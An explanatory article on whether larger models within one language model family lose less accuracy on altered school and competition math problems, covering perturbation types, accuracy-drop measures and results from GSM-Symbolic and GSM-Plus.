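# Model size and robustness to altered problems within language model families

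## Model families, model size and altered problems

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Mathematics benchmarks are popular because a computer can check the final number. A high score does not show how the model reached its answers, so researchers also alter the questions and test the model again. A model is robust if it keeps its original accuracy on the altered questions. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases under one name. Robustness grows with size within a family if the larger models lose less accuracy on altered questions than the smaller ones do, which is a separate matter from whether ability grows with size.

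### One problem in five forms

Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a list of possible alterations with one of these problems, about a woman named Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. The table shortens the paper's wording and gives the woman a new name where the numbers change.

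| Form | Text | Working | Answer | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. What does she earn a day? | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 18 dollars | |
| New name and numbers | Rosa's ducks lay 20 eggs a day. She eats five, bakes with six and sells the rest at 3 dollars each. What does she earn a day? | (20 − 5 − 6) × 3 | 27 dollars | Method only |
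| Reworded | Janet collects 16 duck eggs daily. Three go into breakfast, four into baking, and buyers pay 2 dollars for each one left over. How much money comes in per day? | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 18 dollars | Method and answer |
| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus: her parrot gets two more eggs, which a neighbour replaces. | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 18 dollars | Method and answer |
| Different method | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, sells the rest at one fixed price and earns 18 dollars. What does an egg cost? | 18 ÷ (16 − 3 − 4) | 2 dollars | Neither |

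A perturbation is a deliberate change of this sort, made to see whether the model still solves the problem. Different kinds of perturbation test different things, and a lower score does not mean the same thing for each kind.

New names and numbers usually come from a template, a problem with blanks that a program fills in to generate many versions. The template for Janet's ducks has four number blanks: eggs laid (*a*), eaten (*b*), baked (*c*) and the price (*p*). The answer is (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *p*, provided *a* exceeds *b* + *c*. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built templates of this kind from GSM8K questions and added conditions such as divisibility to keep the answers whole numbers. They also kept the new numbers close to the original range, because they wanted to test reasoning and not long multiplication. By contrast, one of the alterations that Li and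 colleagues define changes 16 eggs to 1,600, and a model that fails there may just be worse at arithmetic with large numbers.

Rewording a problem leaves the calculation unchanged. It is the clearest example of a meaning-preserving perturbation, a change that alters neither the problem's meaning nor its correct answer. Other examples are swapping in synonyms and adding typing errors. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) rewords problems the way a teacher would rephrase an exercise. It argues that GSM-Symbolic's templates change several things at once, which makes the cause of a lower score hard to isolate.

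Adding an irrelevant fact to a problem also leaves the method and answer unchanged, but the solver must now decide what to ignore. How hard that is depends on the added sentence. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) varied three properties of this sentence: whether it stays on the problem's topic, whether it mentions a person related to someone in the problem, and whether its number is similar in magnitude to those already there. A stranger's shoe size is easy to ignore, but Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote sentences that are more tempting to use, such as one saying that five of the kiwis a boy has picked are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still belong in the count, but a solver may take the sentence as a reason to subtract them.

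The last row of the table is a mild example of a hard perturbation, a small change in the text after which the original method of solution no longer works. The solver can still subtract but can no longer multiply by a known price. School arithmetic offers little room for anything stronger, and the clearest cases come from competition mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in that setting. One of its problems seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random to give a presentation, and asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 runs of three neighbouring seats, which gives 1/12. In the altered version the three present in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The trio must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also sit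 in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer falls to 1/36.

Hard perturbations have a drawback as a test of robustness. Huang and colleagues intended the altered problems to need deeper mathematics, so any solver, including a careful human, would be expected to lose some accuracy on them. Added difficulty does not explain a loss of accuracy on problems that have only been reworded.

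### Parameters, families and size series

The standard measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually given in billions. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name and generation. Developers tend to release several sizes together. For example, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a family of models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

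Each size often comes in two versions. The base model has only been pre-trained, by next-token prediction on trillions of tokens of text. The instruction-tuned model, the kind that people use as an assistant, has been trained further on requests and suitable answers. Comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one would mix the effect of size with the effect of this further training, so a size series contains only members of one family at the same stage of training, ordered by parameter count. Models in some newer families, such as those in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), can either answer at once or first write out a long chain of reasoning, and a fair comparison uses the same mode at every size.

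Model size can mean the total number of parameters or the number active for each token. The two are the same in a dense model, which uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing component selects a few of them for each token. Two of the eight Qwen3 models are of this kind. Both have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight at a time, so the larger model has 235 billion parameters but activates only 22 billion per token. Neither count is a neutral basis for placing such a model in a size series. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 36 billion parameters, of which between 4 and 5 billion are active. It ranks just above the family's dense 32-billion-parameter model by total size,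 but next to the 3.7-billion-parameter model by active size.

Dense models can have a milder form of the same problem. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists its smallest model as having 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of 5 billion, because much of the rest is in tables that convert tokens into numbers. Models can still be compared by size, but it is safest to use only dense models and state which parameter count is used.

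Two models from different developers can differ in their training text, how that text was filtered, the tokenizer, the internal design and the later tuning. If the larger model is also more robust, any of these differences could explain it, as could size. Models in one family usually share many of these features, so comparing them rules out some of the other explanations. Some remain, because developers often vary the amount of training text with size, or train the small models to imitate a larger one. A trend within a family is therefore better evidence about size than a trend across developers, but weaker evidence than an experiment in which only size changes.

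### Two opposing expectations

One argument is that larger models will lose less accuracy when the surface of a problem changes, because they learn more general procedures. A model can get Janet's income right because its training taught it a general procedure, such as subtracting what is used and multiplying what remains by the price. The same procedure works for Rosa's ducks without adjustment. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think that models acquire such procedures. Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to simple mathematical questions. Documents that influenced one question tended to influence others that needed the same procedure with different numbers, and the most influential ones often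 showed how to reach a solution. Ruis and colleagues also cite earlier work by Grosse and colleagues, in which larger models drew on training text that was more abstractly related to what they were writing.

The evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second. Ruis and colleagues studied two model sizes and did not set out to measure losses on altered problems, so the claim that a model that uses procedures will lose less on them is still a prediction.

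The opposing argument begins with contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Benchmarks are public, and developers collect huge amounts of training text from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: scraped copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, instruction-tuning data that resembles them, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Developers commonly filter out passages that share long strings of words with a benchmark, but these filters can miss paraphrases and translations. For this reason, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) separates exact contamination, where the training data contains the test item itself, from syntactic contamination, where it contains a rephrased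 version.

Larger models have more capacity to retain what they have seen. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that the larger models of a family reproduce more of their training text word for word. Comparison with a baseline of GPT-2 models of similar size, trained on similar data, indicated that the larger models had memorised the text and were not merely better at guessing how a passage continues. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted copies of a mathematics test in the training data of small models. At any given number of copies, the larger of these models gained more. The largest had only 344 million parameters, so applying the result to commercial families, whose models are far larger, requires a long extrapolation. Still, memorised answers should raise scores on the original problems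 but not on versions with new numbers, and so widen the gap between the two.

Both arguments can hold at once, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the original questions and would solve any question by working it out with probability *q*. Suppose also that the altered questions are no harder than the originals. The model's accuracy is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*q* on the originals and *q* on the altered versions. The gap is *m*(1 − *q*), which grows with memorisation and shrinks with skill. A small model with *m* at 5% and *q* at 40% loses 3 percentage points on the altered questions. A larger model from the same family that has memorised 15% of the originals loses 4.5 points if its *q* is 70%, but only 1.5 points if its *q* is 90%. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School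 Arithmetic*, lean towards a similar hypothesis for the strongest models, that they may have seen the test questions in training and yet reason well enough to solve new ones.

The calculation applies best to problems with new numbers. A reworded problem still has the answer 18, so a model that recognises the Janet problem through the new phrasing can repeat the memorised answer, and the contamination stays hidden. With a hard perturbation, a memorised method can do harm, because the problem looks familiar but the method is wrong for it. Huang and colleagues raise the concern that models apply a learned technique without checking whether it still suits the problem.

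### Scoring higher and losing less

Discussions of size and robustness often fail to distinguish three claims about larger models: that they score higher on altered problems, that they lose fewer percentage points when problems are altered, and that they lose a smaller share of their original score. Only the last two are about robustness. Larger models may score higher on altered problems just because they tend to score higher on everything.

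In a hypothetical example, a small model falls from 40% on the original problems to 30% on the altered versions, while a large model falls from 80% to 68%. The large model still scores far higher on the altered problems. It loses more points than the small model (12 against 10) but a smaller share of its original score (15% against 25%). How the two models compare therefore depends on which of these three measures is reported.

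The claims are not independent, however. If the larger model starts from a higher original score, as it usually does, and loses fewer points, it must also lose a smaller share of its score. If it loses a smaller share, it must also have a higher altered score. The reverse does not hold, because altered scores can rise steadily with model size while the losses shrink, stay level or grow.

Definitions of robustness can blur the difference between how accurate a model is and how much accuracy it loses when problems are altered. *MathRobust-LV* calls a model robust if its performance holds up when the question changes and its baseline accuracy is high. That is a reasonable standard for someone choosing a model to rely on for correct answers. It is unhelpful for measuring how size affects robustness, because a larger model can come closer to meeting it through higher baseline accuracy alone, even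 if it loses just as much accuracy on altered problems.

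## How the accuracy gap is measured

Suppose a small model scores 40% on a set of problems and 32% on altered versions of them, while a large model from the same family scores 90% and 81%. Researchers express such losses in at least six ways. In the table, *A* is a model's accuracy on the originals, *B* is its accuracy on the altered versions, and *g* is the accuracy expected from random guessing, all as fractions between 0 and 1.

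| Measure | Formula | Small model | Large model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *A* − *B* | 8 points | 9 points | Small |
| Relative drop | (*A* − *B*) / *A* | 20% | 10% | Large |
| Chance-corrected relative drop, if each problem had four options (*g* = 0.25) | (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *g*) | 53% | 14% | Large |
| Relative rise in errors | (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *A*) | 13% | 90% | Small |
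| Odds ratio | [*B* / (1 − *B*)] / [*A* / (1 − *A*)] | 0.71 | 0.47 | Small |
| Cohen's *h* | 2 arcsin √*B* − 2 arcsin √*A* | −0.17 | −0.26 | Small |

More testing would not remove the disagreement between the measures, because the example treats the scores as exact.

### Points lost and shares lost

The absolute drop is the net number of extra failures per 100 problems. It suits someone who already uses a model and wants to know how much accuracy it will lose on altered problems. It is less suitable for comparing models with very different scores on the original problems, because a model that scores 13% cannot lose more than 13 points, however fragile it is.

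Image recognition researchers encountered the difference between scoring higher on altered inputs and losing less accuracy to the alterations before language model researchers did. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures degraded by blur, noise and other changes. They measured how much each network's error rate rose from clean to degraded pictures, and divided that rise by the rise for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a newer network, had a much lower error rate than AlexNet on clean pictures (24% against 44%) and a lower one on degraded pictures, but its error rate rose by about as much as AlexNet's when the pictures were degraded.

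The relative drop is the share of a model's original score that is lost when the input is altered. A negative value means that the model did better after the change. Research on language models usually calls this measure the performance drop rate, a name that Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *PromptRobust*. They altered prompts, the instructions that precede a question, with typing errors, synonyms and stray sentences. They judged that absolute drops would not be comparable because their 13 datasets, which ranged from sentiment classification to translation, used different scoring scales. Li and colleagues adopted the name and formula for GSM-Plus, but altered the questions themselves. Terms are still used loosely. For example, the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "accuracy drop" as either an absolute or a percentage difference, so a reported drop of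 10% can mean 10 percentage points or a tenth of the original accuracy.

The choice also matters for real models. GSM-Plus contains 1,319 original questions and eight altered versions of each, which makes 10,552 altered questions. The first two columns of figures below are Li and colleagues' results for the base models of Meta's Llama 2 family, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Llama 2 model | Original | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Rise in errors | Odds ratio |
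|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 13.4% | 8.1% | 5.3 points | 39% | 6% | 0.57 |
| 13 billion | 25.4% | 16.6% | 8.8 points | 35% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 70 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 16.7 points | 29% | 39% | 0.51 |

The largest model loses three times as many points as the smallest, but a smaller share of its original score. The odds ratio hardly changes between the first two sizes and is worst for the third. Part of the relative drop depends little on size. One of the eight alterations removes a necessary fact, and the correct response is to say that it is missing. The open models almost never did so, which alone lowers each model's score by about an eighth of its original value.

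Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing, because a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% with four options. Only the part of the score above that level can reflect ability. If the constructed example had four options, the small model would have only 15 points above guessing and would lose 8 of them. With open numerical answers, as in school arithmetic, the guessing level is close to zero and the correction changes almost nothing. On a four-option test, the correction becomes erratic near the guessing level, where a fall from 27% to 26% counts as losing half of the above-chance score. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) examines the role of luck in a different way, by shuffling the answers of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, among the option labels. It reports that all models lose accuracy, though not equally.

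### Counting failures instead of successes

The relative rise in errors compares a model's failure rate on the altered problems with its failure rate on the originals. The large model in the example fails on 10% of the originals and 19% of the altered problems, so anyone checking its answers has nearly twice as many mistakes to catch. The small model makes only 13% more mistakes on the altered problems.

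Medical statisticians know this problem well, because a treatment's effect can look different depending on whether they compare survival rates or death rates. The Canadian biostatistician Mindel C. Sheps took it up in a 1958 article, *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?*, as Huitfeldt (2022) discusses in *Mindel C. Sheps*. In *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, Shannin and Brumback (2021) calculated that if all four rates are random, the ratio of survival rates and the ratio of death rates conflict one time in six about which of two groups an exposure affects more. They also proved that when the two ratios agree, the absolute difference and the odds ratio agree with them.

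That result gives a check for any pair of models, based on the large model's absolute drop divided by the small model's. If the small model's original accuracy is *A*₁ and the large model's is *A*₂, the large model has the smaller relative drop when this quotient is below *A*₂/*A*₁, which is 2.25 in the example. It has the smaller relative rise in errors only when the quotient is below (1 − *A*₂)/(1 − *A*₁), which is one sixth. Since the small model loses 8 points, the large one is more robust on every measure only if it loses less than about 1.3 points. Leaving chance correction aside, it is less robust on every measure only if it loses more than 18. Between those two values, which model is more robust depends on the measure. The range widens as the original scores move apart, so the smallest and largest members of a family are the hardest to compare.

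The odds ratio treats successes and failures evenly, since counting failures instead would only invert it. Odds are the number of successes per failure, so the large model's odds fall from 9 to about 4.3. The odds ratio is the natural measure if accuracy follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising with the difference between the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. An alteration that adds the same difficulty for both models then gives both the same odds ratio. Under this assumption, the small model's fall from 40% to 32% corresponds to a fall from 90% to about 86% for the large model, which in fact falls to 81%.

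*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026), a re-run of GSM-Symbolic, uses odds ratios. Its statistical model gives each question its own baseline difficulty, because versions of the same question are not independent. Odds ratios estimated this way are called conditional, and those computed from overall accuracies are called marginal, a distinction that *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) also draws. Conditional ratios are usually further from 1, so the two kinds are not directly comparable.

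Cohen's *h* stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where chance variation is smaller and a given change is easier to detect. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues proposed it in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) as a replacement for the performance drop rate. They point out that a fall from 80% to 10% is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 10% to 80% is a drop of −700%, so a few improvements can dominate an average. The rate is also undefined when the original score is zero, which happens constantly when the rate is calculated question by question. Discarding those questions removes the cases where rewording helped. Li and colleagues largely avoid both problems by calculating a single rate over the whole set.

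Two changes with the same *h* are about equally easy to detect with the same number of questions. By the rules of thumb that Ackerman and colleagues cite, the small model's loss in the example is "very small" and the large model's is "small". These labels do not show whether a loss matters in practice.

### Floors and ceilings

A model that does very poorly on the original problems can't score much lower on altered ones, which is called a floor effect. One of Ackerman and colleagues' tests used PopQA, a set of about 14,200 factual questions, and reworded versions of them. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, scored 13% on both. It was the weakest of the seven models tested and had the smallest average change. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 37% to 33% and so looked less robust, although it still answered far more of the altered questions correctly. Within a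 model family, the smallest models are the most likely to show a floor effect, which can make robustness appear to decline with size. To deal with this problem, Zhu and colleagues excluded three of their nine models because they did poorly even on unaltered prompts.

A ceiling effect can hide losses in models with near-perfect accuracy. GPT-4 had the smallest relative drop of the 25 models tested in GSM-Plus, 8.2%, as its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.6%, but its error rate more than doubled, from 6.8% to 14.4%. When a model starts near 100%, its absolute and relative drops are almost equal, and both can look negligible even if its errors multiply. For example, a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% is a relative drop of 2%, but it triples the number of errors.

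High accuracy also makes a model look consistent. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, using 24 versions of the prompt and settings. They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer all 24 times, whether right or wrong. On film reviews, where accuracy was between 95% and 97%, the models were robust on 81% to 94% of examples. If each answer had been correct independently, with a probability equal to the model's average accuracy, they would have been robust on only 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness emerges as models master a task.

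The comparison with independent draws is weaker evidence than it seems because it treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always classifies the same 96% of reviews correctly and always fails on the other 4% would be perfectly consistent, so some excess over the baseline is expected whenever questions differ in difficulty. Their results also include an exception related to size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *GSM-Plus-BN*, a Bangla version of GSM-Plus, from tests on 1,000 original questions and 8,000 variants. There, gpt-oss-20b had the best score on the originals (96%), but gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B were more robust to the alterations.

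### Losses that cancel out

All six measures in the first table are calculated from two overall accuracies, so changes in opposite directions offset each other. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic. When the model worked by writing a Python program, its accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.5%, a net loss of 17 problems. The alteration changed the outcome of 45 problems: 31 correct answers became wrong and 14 wrong answers became correct.

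One remedy is to take only the problems that a model solved in their original form and count how many it fails once they are altered. In Kutakh's figures, this is 31 out of 972, or 3.2%. Research on deliberate attacks uses a similar measure, the attack success rate, which *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists beside the performance drop rate. Li and colleagues report the share of pairs in which a model solves both the original and the variant. If that share is *S* and accuracy on the originals is *A*, the share of originally solved problems that the model fails when altered is 1 − *S*/*A*. For the Llama 2 series, this share is 70%, 61% and 43% from the smallest model to the largest, compared with relative accuracy drops of 39%, 35% and 29%.

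The lost share makes the advantage of the larger Llama models look greater, but it is biased against weak models. A weak model solves some of the originals by luck, and that luck does not carry over to the variants. Part of the 70% loss would probably have occurred on a different set of equally easy questions.

Ackerman and colleagues average the absolute value of *h* over questions to capture changes in both directions. For Llama 3 70B on PopQA, this average was 0.15 (on a scale where 1 is the maximum), while the average with signs was −0.04 because much of the change cancelled out.

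Another measure is the spread, which is the accuracy on the best version of a prompt minus the accuracy on the worst. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task. Testing more versions can widen the spread but not narrow it, so spreads are comparable between models only if the same versions are used for each. Golsefid's own measure is the collapse point, the mildest level of alteration at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's original score. Because this threshold is relative, it is lenient towards strong models. In the constructed example, the small model is exactly at its limit of 32%, whereas the large one could fall to 72%, with almost three times its original errors, without counting as collapsed.

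A stricter method takes the worst result over several types of alteration. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe such a rule in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, their entry in a contest to predict from a model's internal activity whether its correct answers will survive rewriting. The contest's organisers considered only problems that a model always solved in their original form. They measured its accuracy on up to seven types of rewrite, including rewording, new names, distracting facts and typing errors, and took the largest drop:

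Δ = max over types *φ* of (*A* − *B*φ)

An answer counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and as spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. Answers with values in between get no label.

A maximum reflects whichever alteration is harshest. On olympiad problems, this was most often an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so that the correct response is to report that no solution exists. The contradictory premise was decisive in 43% of cases, though that estimate rests on only seven problems. Rewording and similar surface changes were decisive in 10% or less. The label therefore depends heavily on whether a model checks the problem's premises. It also separates models poorly. Any two models with labels for the same problem had the same label, even when one was gpt-oss-120b and the other had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The entry condition may contribute to this agreement, because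 a small model receives labels only on problems that are easy for it.

### Separating difficult questions from sensitive models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats the original wording as just one version among many. It arranges a model's results in a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version, and enters 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of all the entries then splits into two parts:

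total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is the variance of the questions' average scores, which reflects that some questions are harder than others. The second part comes from changes in wording. If a model solves a question in a share *s* of its versions, the variance within that question is *s*(1 − *s*), which is zero if the model always or never succeeds and greatest if it succeeds half the time. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total variance.

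Two models with the same accuracy drop can have different brittleness scores. For example, two models might both answer 50% of questions correctly in every version, so neither has any drop. If the first always solves the same half of the questions, its score is 0, while if the second solves each question in half of its versions, its score is 1.

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways that preserved their meaning. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness in most of the open models, whether smaller ones such as Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B or the 70-billion-parameter Llamas. It accounted for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The same share represents far less instability in a more accurate model, because the total variance is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%.

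A model that picks a new option at random for each version of a question shows no net drop in accuracy on average, but it appears extremely brittle on this score because nearly all of its variance lies within questions. On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, wording accounted for more than half of the variance across models. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models have reached similar competence and now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. But on a test as hard as GPQA, guessing by the smaller models could produce the same pattern.

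## School arithmetic with new names and numbers: the GSM-Symbolic results

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and five colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, an experiment that drew wide attention because it seemed to show that language models cannot reason. They wanted to know whether models work out school arithmetic problems or match them to similar problems in their training data. They did not set out to study model size, but they published scores for all 25 models they tested, including three instruction-tuned sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3, so the results can be compared by size within those two families. These models are long out of date, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

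### One hundred templates

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 questions at random from the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. They turned each into a template and filled it in 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 altered questions. Each model read eight worked examples before every question and then wrote out its reasoning step by step. To keep chance out of the answers, the models always wrote the most probable next token, except for OpenAI's two o1 models, which did not allow this setting. In the published table, 22 of the 25 models have a lower average score across the 50 altered sets than on the original questions.

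The new numbers can make a question harder. In an example template from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. The original question has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, so the tube holds 14 balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 balls, so it cannot reproduce the original question. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an article from ICLR Blogposts, points this out and estimates the effect on accuracy from separate tests of addition. With ranges closer to the original numbers, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right about 87% of the time, compared with 82% with the template's ranges. For Llama 3 8B, the figures are 99% and 98%. In a later re-run, Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole set.

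Mirzadeh and colleagues consider arithmetic a minor factor. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the altered questions. If each solution had four equations, that difference would add about two wrong answers per 100 questions, whereas the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Arithmetic errors could explain more of the drop in a model that is worse at arithmetic, so any advantage of the larger models may come partly from more reliable arithmetic.

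### Opposite trends in Gemma 2 and Phi-3

Several base models in the published table share figures with their instruction-tuned versions, down to the decimal. The two versions of Gemma 2 9B, for example, match in five of the seven columns. The two versions of Llama 3 8B have different scores on the original questions (61% and 74%) but the same score on the altered ones (74.6%), so the base model appears to gain almost 14 points from the alteration. Most likely, someone copied figures from one row to the other. In the re-run, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B scored 69% and 86% on the originals, which suggests that the shared figure of 87% belongs to the instruction-tuned model. The table below therefore uses only instruction-tuned models. Its drops and odds ratios are calculated from the published scores, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no loss.

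| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 46.0% | 40.1% | 5.9 points | 13% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 points | 9% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0% | 88.3% | 3.7 points | 4% | 0.66 |
| Phi-3 mini, 3.8 billion | 85.0% | 80.7% | 4.3 points | 5% | 0.74 |
| Phi-3 small, 7 billion | 89.0% | 83.7% | 5.3 points | 6% | 0.63 |
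| Phi-3 medium, 14 billion | 89.0% | 82.5% | 6.5 points | 7% | 0.58 |

Gemma 2 becomes steadily more robust with size when judged by relative drop, but not when judged by the other measures. The 27-billion-parameter model does better than the 9-billion one on every measure, but the smallest model's rank depends on the measure. It loses the largest share of its score, yet it has the best odds ratio, and its errors rise by only 11%, compared with 61% for the 9-billion model and 46% for the 27-billion one.

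In Phi-3, the drop in score grows with model size on every measure. Phi-3 small and medium have the same original score, so which of them looks more robust doesn't depend on the measure.

Neither trend is reliable, because with only 100 original questions, each one is worth a full percentage point. Phi-3 medium loses 1.2 points more than Phi-3 small, which is about one question. Mirzadeh and colleagues also report scores on the full GSM8K test set, a second baseline that is more precise but consists mostly of questions without a template. Against this baseline, Phi-3 small and medium both lose 4.8 points and Phi-3 mini loses 3.0. The Gemma 2 models lose 7.4, 6.2 and 1.4 points from smallest to largest, with odds ratios of 0.74, 0.65 and 0.87. The 27-billion-parameter model is now the most robust of the three on every measure, mainly because its baseline score is 89.7% instead of 92.0%.

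If the Phi-3 trend is real, it could mean the larger models had memorised more of the test. Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match the difficulty of GSM8K and found that some models, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on them than their GSM8K scores would predict. But that finding is about Phi models in general and does not establish a difference between sizes.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 95% on the original problems, so unequal starting points don't complicate this comparison. With new names and numbers, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points and GPT-4o mini's by 3.3. This is consistent with larger models being more robust, but it isn't a proper test because OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

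### Added clauses and added difficulty

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions with one or two extra clauses, called GSM-P1 and GSM-P2. Their example is about the price of a phone call:

- In the basic version, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31.
- P1 adds a further reduction to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes. The cost is now 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24.
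- P2 also adds a 25% discount on bills above $10, which brings the cost down to $18.

The table gives the scores on both versions, with losses measured from the 100 originals.

| Model | Originals | P1 | P2 | Relative drop, P1 | Relative drop, P2 | Odds ratio, P1 | Odds ratio, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 46.0% | 19.5% | 4.5% | 58% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
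| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 12% | 31% | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 25% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Phi-3 small | 89.0% | 72.0% | 50.7% | 19% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Phi-3 medium | 89.0% | 75.8% | 53.1% | 15% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The larger models in both families do better here by relative drop and by odds ratio. They also do better by absolute drop, except that on P2 the smallest Gemma 2 model loses fewer points than the 9-billion-parameter model (41.5 against 45.2) because its score falls almost to zero and can't fall much further.

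The extra clauses also make the problems longer and harder, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that robustness grows with size. Suppose one model gets each step of a solution right 98% of the time and another 90% of the time. Two more steps multiply the first model's accuracy by 0.98², or about 0.96, and the second's by 0.90², or 0.81. The first model loses 4% of its score and the second loses 19%, although neither has become less reliable at a single step. The ICLR Blogposts article likewise notes that the chance of getting every operation in an arithmetic problem right falls exponentially as operations are added.

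Results on GSM-M1, a version with one clause removed, support this reading. The smallest Gemma 2 model rose 17 points, from 40.1% to 57.2%, while the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models gained 5 and 2. The small model is sensitive to whether a problem is made longer or shorter, as one would expect of a weaker solver.

Steps of equal difficulty cannot fully explain the decline, however, because each added clause would then reduce a model's remaining score by the same share. Gemma 2 9B loses 14% of its GSM-Symbolic score with the first added clause and 39% of what remains with the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this acceleration as a sign that models do not reason formally, since the number of steps grows only linearly. But the second clause may be harder than the first. In the phone problem, it requires comparing an amount with a threshold and then calculating a percentage. Mirzadeh and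 colleagues also note that a clause does not always add exactly one step.

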